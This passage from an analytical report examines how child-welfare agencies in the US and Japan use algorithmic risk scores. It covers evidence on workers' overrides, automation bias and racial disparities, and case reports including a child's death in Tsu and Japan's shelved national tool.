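- **Services already in place.** Teams justified four screen-outs by pointing out that a social worker already knew the family or that someone had referred a parent to a substance-abuse counsellor.

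This knowledge can also mislead workers. For example, they repeatedly doubted what young children said, and a frightened child may have nobody else to speak for them.

In one case, a team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent. The child no longer stayed overnight with that parent, but stayed for periods with a new step-parent. Suppose the child's chance of removal was 35 percent before the team considered this. If such an arrangement is twice as common among similar children who stay at home as among those whom courts remove, the chance falls to about 21 percent. But the team also has to ask about the step-parent. If that person has a history of violence, and such a history is four times as common among removed children as among those who stay at home, the chance rises to about 52 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation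 assumes the two facts are independent, but the example shows why a team shouldn't stop at the first fact that makes a high score look wrong.

Another team screened out a report of neglect that had a score of 19. One worker argued that the child did not seem malnourished, had small pieces of soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school that day. The model had none of this information, but most children removed by courts are not malnourished either. If the worker's description fits 95 percent of similar children who stay at home and 90 percent of those removed, it lowers a 30 percent risk of removal only to 29 percent. The allegation may have fallen short of the legal definition of neglect, which would have been a better reason to screen it out.

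Workers also need to know what data the model uses, so they can tell whether the score already reflects a fact. Douglas County's workers often assumed that the model counted parents' criminal records, which it did not. One worker explained a low score by saying that the only thing in the family's past was a drink-driving charge. The model had no data on the charge, so a worker who believed the score already accounted for it could give it too little weight.

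Grimon and Mills think the score in Larimer County helped by leaving workers more time for facts like these. The Douglas transcripts make that plausible, but the teams there saw the score only after they had spent most of their time on the report.

### When Allegheny's screeners saw the wrong score

Researchers worry that people who use such tools will follow a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong ("automation bias") or ignore a useful tool because it sometimes errs ("algorithm aversion"). Allegheny County accidentally gave screeners false scores, which created a chance to see which of these mistakes they make. No agency could ethically do this on purpose.

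After the tool's launch in August 2016, faulty database queries sometimes returned zero for counts and yes-or-no variables, so the software scored some families on incomplete information. The county later found and disclosed the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares the scores screeners saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from the corrected records. Most were the same or close, but some reports had wrongly carried or lacked the high-risk flag.

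| What screeners saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk flag, all reports | 66% |
| High-risk flag, shown in error | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff followed 66 percent of all flags, but the rate was nine percentage points lower for wrong flags. The difference between wrong and correct flags is slightly larger, because the 66 percent includes the wrong ones. Still, staff investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged reports. A longer 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports a slight automation bias in cases where screening out a report needed a supervisor's approval.

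Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others. They investigated reports that should have had the high-risk flag at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in the 11 to 15 range, compared with 15 percent of the others.

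This is the best evidence that workers can protect children from a faulty tool. The software was treating parts of the history as blank, but workers could look up the correct history in the county's records. They don't seem to have identified the fault, and they didn't need to. Some of the "errors" were not errors when the screener saw the score, because staff sometimes changed a record later, for instance by naming a different alleged perpetrator, and the recalculated score reflected the change.

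The study is less informative about correctly calculated scores that are wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the corrected score as their standard, so a screener who investigates every family with a long history will tend to look right whether or not the children are in danger. The case openings don't fully solve this problem, because investigators can see the same history. To correct a properly calculated score, a screener usually needs information that isn't in the records, such as what the caller has just said.

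### Differences between workers

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's screeners had learned to make decisions before they had a score, and ask whether people trained with one would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of child-abuse hotline screening, gives some reason to doubt it. Senior workers were far more likely than newer colleagues to screen in a report, even when the score and other features of the case were similar. Newer workers' decisions were closer to the scores than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed.

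Senior workers may see dangers that newer staff miss and the score doesn't reflect. Or they may just be more cautious, and so find more endangered children but also send investigators to more families who don't need them. The comparison shows that a family's chance of an investigation depends partly on who handles the report, but it can't show which group is right. The study recommends that agencies with high staff turnover find ways to preserve what experienced workers know. Otherwise, the workers best able to recognise a bad score may leave before teaching others to do so.

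### Workers compared with an automatic rule

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny staff who used the score with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and no others. They calculated that the rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and White children, compared with 9 points for the staff.

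The county then told them that some of its identification numbers had confused one child with another, and sent better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
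| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Rule: a score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rule: the high-risk flag only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The last row follows from the study's figures, though it is not one of the main results, and it makes the comparison fairer. The main rule would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of these children, while staff investigated about 47 percent, so part of the rule's larger gap could come from investigating more families. But a rule based on the flag alone would have led to far fewer investigations than staff carried out, and still produced a larger gap than theirs. The finding that staff decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score therefore seems sound.

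But the gap when staff used the score was almost the same as before the tool existed. "Reducing" the algorithm's disparities may therefore mean little more than that staff kept deciding much as they had before. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used a longer period and more adjustments, found that the gap narrowed after the launch. This doesn't conflict with the finding that staff reduced the algorithm's disparities, which compares staff with a hypothetical rule rather than with their own past decisions.

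The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the rule was accurate for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the new analysis, the rule was accurate for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which was more accurate. Neither analysis compared the two fairly, because both measured accuracy by later removals and new reports, which an investigation can affect.

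Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed staff to find out why they disagreed with scores. One screener recommended investigating a report about a single mother of four, despite its score of 11. The caller had alleged drug use and neglect, some of the children had serious dental problems, and one had recently missed school. The screener said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough. Another wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and visiting the family would not protect him. That is close to the kind of decisive fact Meehl had in mind, as long as no other child in the home is at risk.

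Most of the workers thought the tool overrated families with long records of public services and underrated those who paid for private help, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Because Black families in the county tend to have longer records, giving those records less weight would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. Five screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported, while two screeners and three of the four supervisors said they did not look at it. Screeners' adjustments count only if a supervisor, who makes the final decision, accepts them.

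### What Allegheny's staff knew about the tool

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes more fully what appear to be the same visits, in which researchers spent about 37 hours with nine screeners and four supervisors. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmations of what workers said.

After five years with the tool, most of the staff knew very little about how it worked. One screener asked the interviewer which information it used. The lack of knowledge was partly deliberate, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew the details would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. So staff experimented, guessing scores before running the tool and sometimes rerunning it without a family member to see what changed.

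They learned a lot this way, but some of it was wrong. They knew that past reports and young children tended to raise the score. They also believed that larger families scored higher. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a report and watched the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data, and such experiences led some staff to distrust the tool altogether.

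An earlier survey was much more reassuring. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) reports that 94 percent of screening staff said they understood what the score predicted and 89 percent its data sources. These percentages would be consistent with a group of just 18 people. The survey also relied on workers' own reports of whether they understood the tool, while the researchers in 2021 could watch them try to explain it.

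Staff also misjudged the score's influence on their own decisions. One screener said the score had never changed any of their recommendations. The researchers then watched the same person switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough to trigger the default. Interviews alone would therefore have understated the tool's effect.

Even workers who understood the score could have good reasons to set it aside. Screeners see their job as finding children who are in danger now, whereas the model predicts removal within two years. One screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. Several were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how to weigh it against an allegation that sounded minor. Most found the score useful mainly when they were unsure, and like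 the teams in Douglas County, they got little from mid-range scores.

### The right to override and the conditions for using it

Allegheny's supervisors formally have full discretion, and they used it in the tool's first year. Allegheny County states that they sent only 63 percent of flagged reports to investigation, and 30 percent of those in the lowest band. Cheng and colleagues, who counted children instead of reports and used corrected scores over a longer period, found that supervisors had overridden the flag for 21 percent of flagged children. By both counts, the flag did not dictate decisions. But override rates don't show whether the overrides were right or whether supervisors were able to use their discretion well.

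By 2021 some staff felt pressure not to override the tool. An internal analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often staff overrode the flag, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to justify every override in writing. The form was supposed to let them report suspect scores, but those who did often got no reply or were told why the score was correct. Some stopped reporting them, and workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had.

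The county has a good reason to review overrides, because a bad one can leave a child in danger. But supervisors have to explain their decision only when they reject a flag, even if the flag was wrong, so following it is safer for them. Reviewing a random sample of decisions to follow or reject flags would remove that incentive and still catch careless overrides.

Workers also need time to find a reason to disagree with a score. Allegheny says a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, which should leave time to check records. But the work comes in bursts, and one screener admitted following the score more often when in a hurry. If overriding a score requires extra written work, it is least attractive when staff are busiest, which is also when they are most likely to miss a wrong score.

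Training was limited in both places. Douglas County gave its workers three hours, and some admitted they had not read the materials. Allegheny's staff remembered learning how to run the tool but little about what went into it. Workers need to know which facts the model already uses, or they may count a fact twice or not at all. They also need to know how often removal follows each score, or they may treat a low risk as a moderate one. They don't need to know the weight of every variable.

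Workers tried to influence the score despite the secrecy. One worker, who believed that allegations affected the score, avoided entering too many if they would raise it unfairly. This is more harmful than an open override, because the incomplete entry stays in the family's record and nobody reviews the reason for it.

Screeners in both counties could read the underlying records and question the caller, which is probably why the wrong scores did so little damage. In Allegheny, however, the supervisor decides without having spoken to the caller. If the screener's summary leaves out that a father has had no contact with a child for years, the supervisor sees only his record and the high score. Supervisors can send a report back for more information, but they would have to suspect that something is missing.

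*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, by Saxena and Guha, draws on two years of ethnographic observation at an agency in Wisconsin. Caseworkers there had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithmic tools. When a tool worked badly or didn't suit the case, they had to sort out the resulting problems themselves, on top of their normal work. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work". It takes time that workers could spend with families, and accuracy tests don't measure it.

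Saxena and Guha report that one simple tool at the agency, designed around the effects of trauma, led to better outcomes for families. The agency had invested heavily in the support that workers needed to use it properly, so some or all of the benefit may have come from that support. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare* describes a similar pattern at two county agencies, where staff's views of a tool's usefulness depended on how the agency introduced it, how complex it was and how well people communicated about it.

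### Checking whether overrides were right

Observation can show how workers reason and what stops them from disagreeing with a score, but not how often their disagreements are right. In Allegheny, the researchers watched screeners make only 7 recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. If one decision in 20 were a serious mistake, a sample of 21 would include none about a third of the time. The researchers also couldn't have recognised most mistakes at the time, because any harm to a screened-out child would come later.

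Allegheny already collects much of the data a better test would need. Supervisors record why they override a flag, and the county has linked its files to hospital records before. The county could group the overridden reports by reason and compare later injuries among children with similar scores. None of these reports led to an immediate investigation, so the comparison would avoid much of the distortion that investigations cause. For example, the county might find that children were injured half as often when the supervisor's reason was that a dangerous parent had left as when it was that the history was "old". Supervisors would then have grounds to trust the first reason more.

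Comparing injury rates among children whose flags supervisors overrode for even two common reasons could take several years of records. In the county's earlier study, about 2 in 100 of the highest-risk children had a hospital visit for an abuse-related injury. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 4 percent, the county would need about 1,100 children for each reason. Supervisors overrode the flags of a few thousand children in the tool's first two years, but for many different reasons.

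## Case reports: a child's death, withdrawn tools and families' complaints

A four-year-old girl died in Tsu, in Japan's Mie Prefecture, on 26 May 2023. Fifteen months earlier her nursery had reported bruises on her face, and the local child guidance centre had decided to leave her at home. The prefecture's AI system gave a figure of 39 percent for her case the day after the centre decided, although The Japan Times reported in July 2023 that officials had made their decision "based on an artificial intelligence assessment".

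A case report covers one child or one tool in enough detail to show where things went wrong. In Mie, most of the failures had little to do with the AI.

### What the 39 percent measured

A Japanese child guidance centre can take a child from home into temporary custody, usually for up to two months. Mie's system compares the entries on a new case's risk assessment sheet with those from past cases and shows how often officials took the child into custody in similar cases. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), two Osaka University researchers who retraced the press coverage, explain that the 39 percent was the custody rate in similar past cases.

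The 39 percent figure described what officials had done in past cases, not the girl's chance of being hurt. If officials had often misjudged cases like hers, the figure would reflect those mistakes. Custody also depends on whether a bed is free, and Kishimoto and Kudo note that the prefecture's two custody facilities had 35 places in total.

It is hard to say whether 39 percent was high. Japan's centres handled about 215,000 abuse cases in fiscal 2022 and took children into custody about 30,000 times, a rate of roughly 14 percent. By that standard, 39 percent was nearly three times as high and a reason to worry.

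But the way developers train such a model can change what its output means. A government-funded report led by Kota Takaoka, whose team developed the system, describes a model trained on 6,924 Mie cases to reproduce officials' custody decisions. Officials had taken children into custody in 14 percent of the cases, so the researchers added artificial custody cases to the training data. If that made the two outcomes equally common and nobody corrected for it afterwards, an output of 39 percent would correspond to a real custody rate of about 9 percent, below the 14 percent average. The version in daily use may have worked differently. Still, a caseworker who saw "39%" on her tablet would have needed to know whether it meant a real custody rate of 39 percent or one closer to 9 percent.

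The head of the centre later said the figure had matched specialists' sense of the case. That is weak reassurance, because if a model is trained to copy officials' decisions, its output should match their judgment.

### What officials knew about the girl

The prefecture's review committee for child-abuse deaths, 三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会 (2024), reconstructed the case from agency records and interviews. The mother had given birth at home without medical care. Eight days later she left the baby at a hospital's baby hatch in Kumamoto, saying she wanted to raise the child but could not afford to. The girl lived in infant homes until March 2021 and did not see her mother for more than a year and nine months of that time. The centre closed the case on the day the girl went home.

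In August 2021 the mother told a family support centre that she could not feel the girl was her own child. In October the girl arrived at nursery unable to stand, and her sister said that an ogre had done it. The mother said the girl had fallen out of bed.

On 8 February 2022 the nursery reported bruises on both of the girl's cheeks and both ears. The girl said her mother had squeezed and bumped her. Officials should have gone to see the child first, but they started with the mother. They spoke to her at the front door and did not inspect the bed or the toy box, where the injuries had supposedly happened. The committee thinks the mother made a much better impression than the officials expected from her history, and that this contrast reassured them too much.

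Officials ticked "no" on the risk assessment sheet for items they had not checked. The AI system uses the same sheet, so this probably lowered its estimate of the girl's risk as well. Later analysis cannot separate these items from those where officials checked and found nothing, because both are recorded as "no".

The prefecture's written rules gave a clearer warning than the model did. Mie's presentation on the system lists grounds for considering custody, and the first is an injury or bruise on the abdomen or above the neck. Another is losing contact with the parent or child while the centre is supervising the family. The girl's bruises met the first ground in February 2022, and her disappearance from nursery a few months later should have raised the issue of lost contact. According to the presentation, staff should also put a child's safety above their relationship with the parents and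 accept that some custody decisions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

| Date | New information | What the centre did |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2022 | Mother says she doubts she can raise the girl well | Plans a home visit, which lapses when the caseworker changes |
| July–August 2022 | Girl stops attending nursery, which asks for a home visit | No visit |
| November–December 2022 | Girl has missed a health check, and the nursery asks again | Phones the mother without reaching her, and checks that the eldest sister is at school |
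| January–February 2023 | Mother stops sending the nursery weekly absence messages | A contractor phones the sister's school |
| 17 May 2023 | Centre realises it has not seen the girl for about ten months | Two days later, asks the city to schedule a visit |

An ambulance took the girl to hospital on 25 May, and she died the next morning. Police later arrested her mother on suspicion of inflicting injuries that caused her death. The committee concluded that a caseworker who met the girl in December 2022 might have noticed signs of neglect. It also criticised the centre for treating the sister's attendance at school as evidence about the girl. The girl was the only daughter the mother had lived apart from, and the mother's worries were about her.

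Nobody updated the 39 percent figure during those months because officials had no new meeting with the family to record, so it did not reflect the missed nursery days, the missed health check or the unanswered calls.

### What the review concluded about the AI

The committee found that officials barely used the AI result when they decided against custody. Staff normally could not see a result until the next day, and there was no sign in the login records that the caseworker or her superiors had looked at it on the day of the decision. AiCAN, which supplies the system, replied that the software was designed to show results immediately, so the delay seems to have come from how the prefecture ran it. Staff mostly used their tablets to share photographs and notes.

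In this case, then, officials made a bad decision without an AI result, which is almost the reverse of what the first headlines described. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the AI became a scapegoat and drew attention away from the people who had made the decision.

The committee recommended better data, better software and more training so that staff would use the system more, and the prefecture promised to make sure staff checked the system's risk assessments. This probably would not have helped the girl. Officials who saw 39 percent before deciding might have felt free to leave her at home, since the figure meant that their colleagues had usually left such children at home. Two of the prefecture's other responses address the failure more directly. Its centres must now make sure someone sees every child on their caseload in person, and must reassess the risk when a child stops attending nursery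 without a clear reason.

A single death can't show how often such failures happen. Suppose 1,000 children had similar figures, officials left them all at home, and one died. An investigator who reads only that child's file will find missed warnings, but many of the other 999 files may contain the same warnings. To learn whether the system or the officials' judgement was at fault, the prefecture would have to follow all the children, including those whose cases ended well and were never reviewed.

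### The national tool that Japan shelved

While Mie was using AiCAN's system, the Japanese government was developing a separate tool for child guidance centres across the country, partly to support inexperienced staff. In slides for a January 2022 meeting, the health ministry already listed differences between the AI's judgement and veteran workers' instincts as a problem.

In March 2025 the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project, had spent about 1 billion yen, found errors in 60 percent of cases and would not introduce the tool. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, the sum appears to cover several years of specification, design, prototypes and testing. The developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of abuse. A worker answered 91 questions, such as whether the child was injured, and the tool produced scores from 0 to 100 for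 the need for custody and the risk of recurrence.

The agency based its decision on a test described in Nomura Research Institute's *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025). In September and October 2024, centres run by ten local governments supplied a total of 100 past cases. Staff re-enacted the emergency meeting at which they would normally decide about custody, agreed on answers to the tool's questions and entered them. Senior staff then said whether the scores seemed right.

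| Senior staff's opinion of the score | Need for custody | Risk of recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

The "60 percent" is therefore a rate of disagreement with senior staff. It is not an error rate like the ones reported for the English and Danish models, because nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children. The staff also knew how their centre had handled each case, which could have made that decision look more clearly right than it had at the time. And the centres chose the cases to cover different types of abuse and outcome, so the percentages may not hold for an ordinary month's reports.

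The reasons staff gave are more persuasive than the percentage. They described problems that more training cases would not have solved. No question covered some important facts, such as a child's fear of a parent or a grandparent who could take the child in. The answers to other questions were too coarse, so a scratch could get the same tick as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor earlier report could get the same tick as a series of serious ones.

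In the Mie case, the girl's weight hardly rose in her first year at nursery, and she went from slightly heavy for her age to slightly thin. The committee regarded this as an important sign of possible neglect. The national tool's question about weight applied only to children at least two standard deviations below the average, and staff in the test complained that it missed children who had lost weight through serious neglect. A change like the girl's could easily have gone unrecorded too.

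Nomura had set three conditions for a national launch. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, staff had to be able to use the tool in the time available, and no high-risk case could receive a low score. No model or group of caseworkers could meet the last condition, but the tool would have failed even a much more lenient standard, since 41 of 100 custody scores were judged too low. It did better on the time condition. Most staff thought they could fit the questions into their usual meetings, though not in the most urgent cases.

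Staff worried most about their newest colleagues, whom the tool was supposed to help. They might form a false first impression from a low score and lack the experience to question it. In April 2023, almost half of the country's child welfare officers had been in the job for less than three years.

The test did not measure how often first-year officers working alone agree with senior staff, so there is no way to tell whether the tool's 37 percent agreement rate is better or worse than theirs. The agency's caution is still easy to defend, since it would have been giving the same tool to every centre in the country. Officially, the agency has postponed the tool rather than abandoned it.

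### What replaced it

The agency's next project was software that transcribes and summarises interviews, because writing records takes up much of officers' time. Nomura suggests that these records could eventually train a better risk model that learns from written descriptions as well as ticked boxes.

In January 2026 the Children and Families Agency invited bids for a further stage. Its *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) covers a new version of the system for sharing information about children in need of protection. It also covers running "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for child guidance centres on the government's cloud, with a contract until March 2027. The notice does not describe the tools, but they are probably for transcription and summaries, since the agency had used almost the same name in its budget for the transcription project. Nothing in the notice indicates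 that risk scoring has returned.

A much simpler idea from Nomura's report would have been more relevant in Tsu. Software could take the date of each child's last face-to-face meeting from the case records and alert a manager when more than three months had passed. It would need no prediction and no training data about harm. In the girl's case, it would have sent an alert well before the end of 2022 if the centre had recorded its meetings properly. Many centres would first have to reorganise their records, because some keep them as free text in Word or Excel files.

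Kishimoto and Kudo argue that Japanese officials tend to continue failing projects because stopping one counts as an admission of error, and they recommend that agencies set the conditions for stopping before they begin. The national tool is a fairly good example of an agency stopping in time, even though newspapers and social media treated it as a scandal. The agency found the problem when it tested the tool on old cases, before any score could affect a child.

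### Illinois and Oregon

Illinois's child-welfare department bought Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children in open cases for their risk of death or serious injury, from the non-profit Eckerd Connections and its software partner Mindshare Technology. Jackson and Marx (2017), in the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, reported that the software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, including 369 with a probability of 100 percent. Other children died with little warning from the software. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it did not seem to predict much.

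Caseworkers could see that something was wrong without an evaluation. If the figures had been calibrated, at least 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. Workers who receive thousands of such alerts can't treat each one as an emergency, so they are likely to miss any that are justified. The unflagged deaths are weaker evidence against the tool, since even a good model will miss some. The alerts also don't show how the tool affected caseworkers' decisions, which Parker and colleagues studied later.

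Oregon gave a different reason for dropping its tool, a score modelled partly on Allegheny's that hotline workers had used since 2018. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported that the state's Department of Human Services would stop using the score at the end of the month, to reduce racial disparities in which families it investigated. The department planned to replace it with Structured Decision Making, the questionnaire common in other states, and a spokesman said the score would not fit into the new process. The announcement came a few weeks after the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores.

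Oregon's decision shows that an agency can replace a score with a questionnaire, but not that families are treated more equally afterwards. An agency's stated reason for withdrawing a tool is good evidence of its managers' concerns, but much weaker evidence of the tool's effects. To find out which system was fairer, the state would have had to compare investigation rates and later harm under both.

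### New York City's model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services uses a model when it is already investigating a family. Lecher (2025), in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, reported that the model uses 279 variables and that the agency built it from cases in 2013 and 2014 in which a child suffered severe harm. The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings and the caregivers' physical and mental health.

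Severe harm is a closer match than removal to what caseworkers are trying to prevent, but records of it still depend partly on which families the agency was already investigating. Parents cannot change most of the listed variables. Joyce McMillan, who campaigns for families under investigation in the city, objected that the model "generalizes people".

The city says that the score only helps choose which open investigations get an extra review, and that staff make the decisions about children. This is an important difference from a hotline score, because a high score here does not start an investigation. The extra review could help a family if an experienced colleague noticed that the evidence against them was weak, or it could lead to more questions and a longer investigation. The Markup's documents show how the agency designed the model, but finding out which effect is more common would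 require comparing similar families with and without the extra review.

### Parents who don't know their score

Parents in New York don't learn whether the model has flagged them, and neither do their lawyers. Allegheny County doesn't give families their scores either, as the Associated Press reported in 2022. This secrecy makes individual complaints very hard to assess.

The Associated Press described one such complaint in 2023. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their baby daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital because she was dehydrated and refusing to eat, and the county later took her into foster care. The Hackneys wondered whether the screening tool had counted their disabilities against them. They had some reason to, since the ACLU's audit found that behavioural health records could raise a score. But a hospital's call about a dangerously dehydrated baby might well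 have led to an investigation without any score, and investigators in Allegheny don't see the scores. Neither the Hackneys nor an outsider could tell whether the tool had played any part.

Interviews and workshops are better for finding out what parents want than what a tool did to them. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including agency staff, service providers and parents who had dealt with child-protection agencies. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* reports that participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they already distrusted the agencies. Explaining the tools better might reduce that unease, but it won't reassure a parent who mainly fears the investigator. The finding of distrust is more credible because two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had helped to build the Allegheny tool.

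For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that risk models would make existing problems worse. They suggested using the data to support families instead, and making changes that needed little or no technology. People who join such workshops may have had worse experiences than most, so the results can't show how common these views are.

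### Correcting the record

Parents often know things that aren't in an agency's records. A mother may know that her partner moved out two years ago, that the county has confused him with another man of the same name, or that an old allegation came from a relative in a custody dispute. She can't point this out if she doesn't know which records the agency used.

A parent couldn't correct errors in her file before the hotline scores a report, because a warning call could put a child at risk or give an abusive parent time to prepare. Once an investigator has visited, the agency could give her a list of the people and events in the family's file. That would be enough for her to find a mistaken identity or a missing court decision, so the agency wouldn't have to reveal the model's weights. The correction would come too late for the first score but would improve the next one, and many families are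 reported more than once.

Britain's barring service already does something similar by letting people respond to the evidence before it bars them. A child-protection agency could not wait for a response before visiting a child who may be in danger, but it could offer the same right after the visit.

Other people besides parents know facts that are missing from the file, and some parents will want to keep facts out of it. In Tsu, the girl said who had hurt her, her sister gave a frightened child's version of another injury, and nursery staff twice asked the centre to visit. A right of correction that belonged only to the mother would have excluded all of them. The mother also supplied some of the most worrying information when she told the centre that the girl might not need her. Officials had that statement in their notes, and they should have visited because of it, whatever percentage the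 tablet showed.
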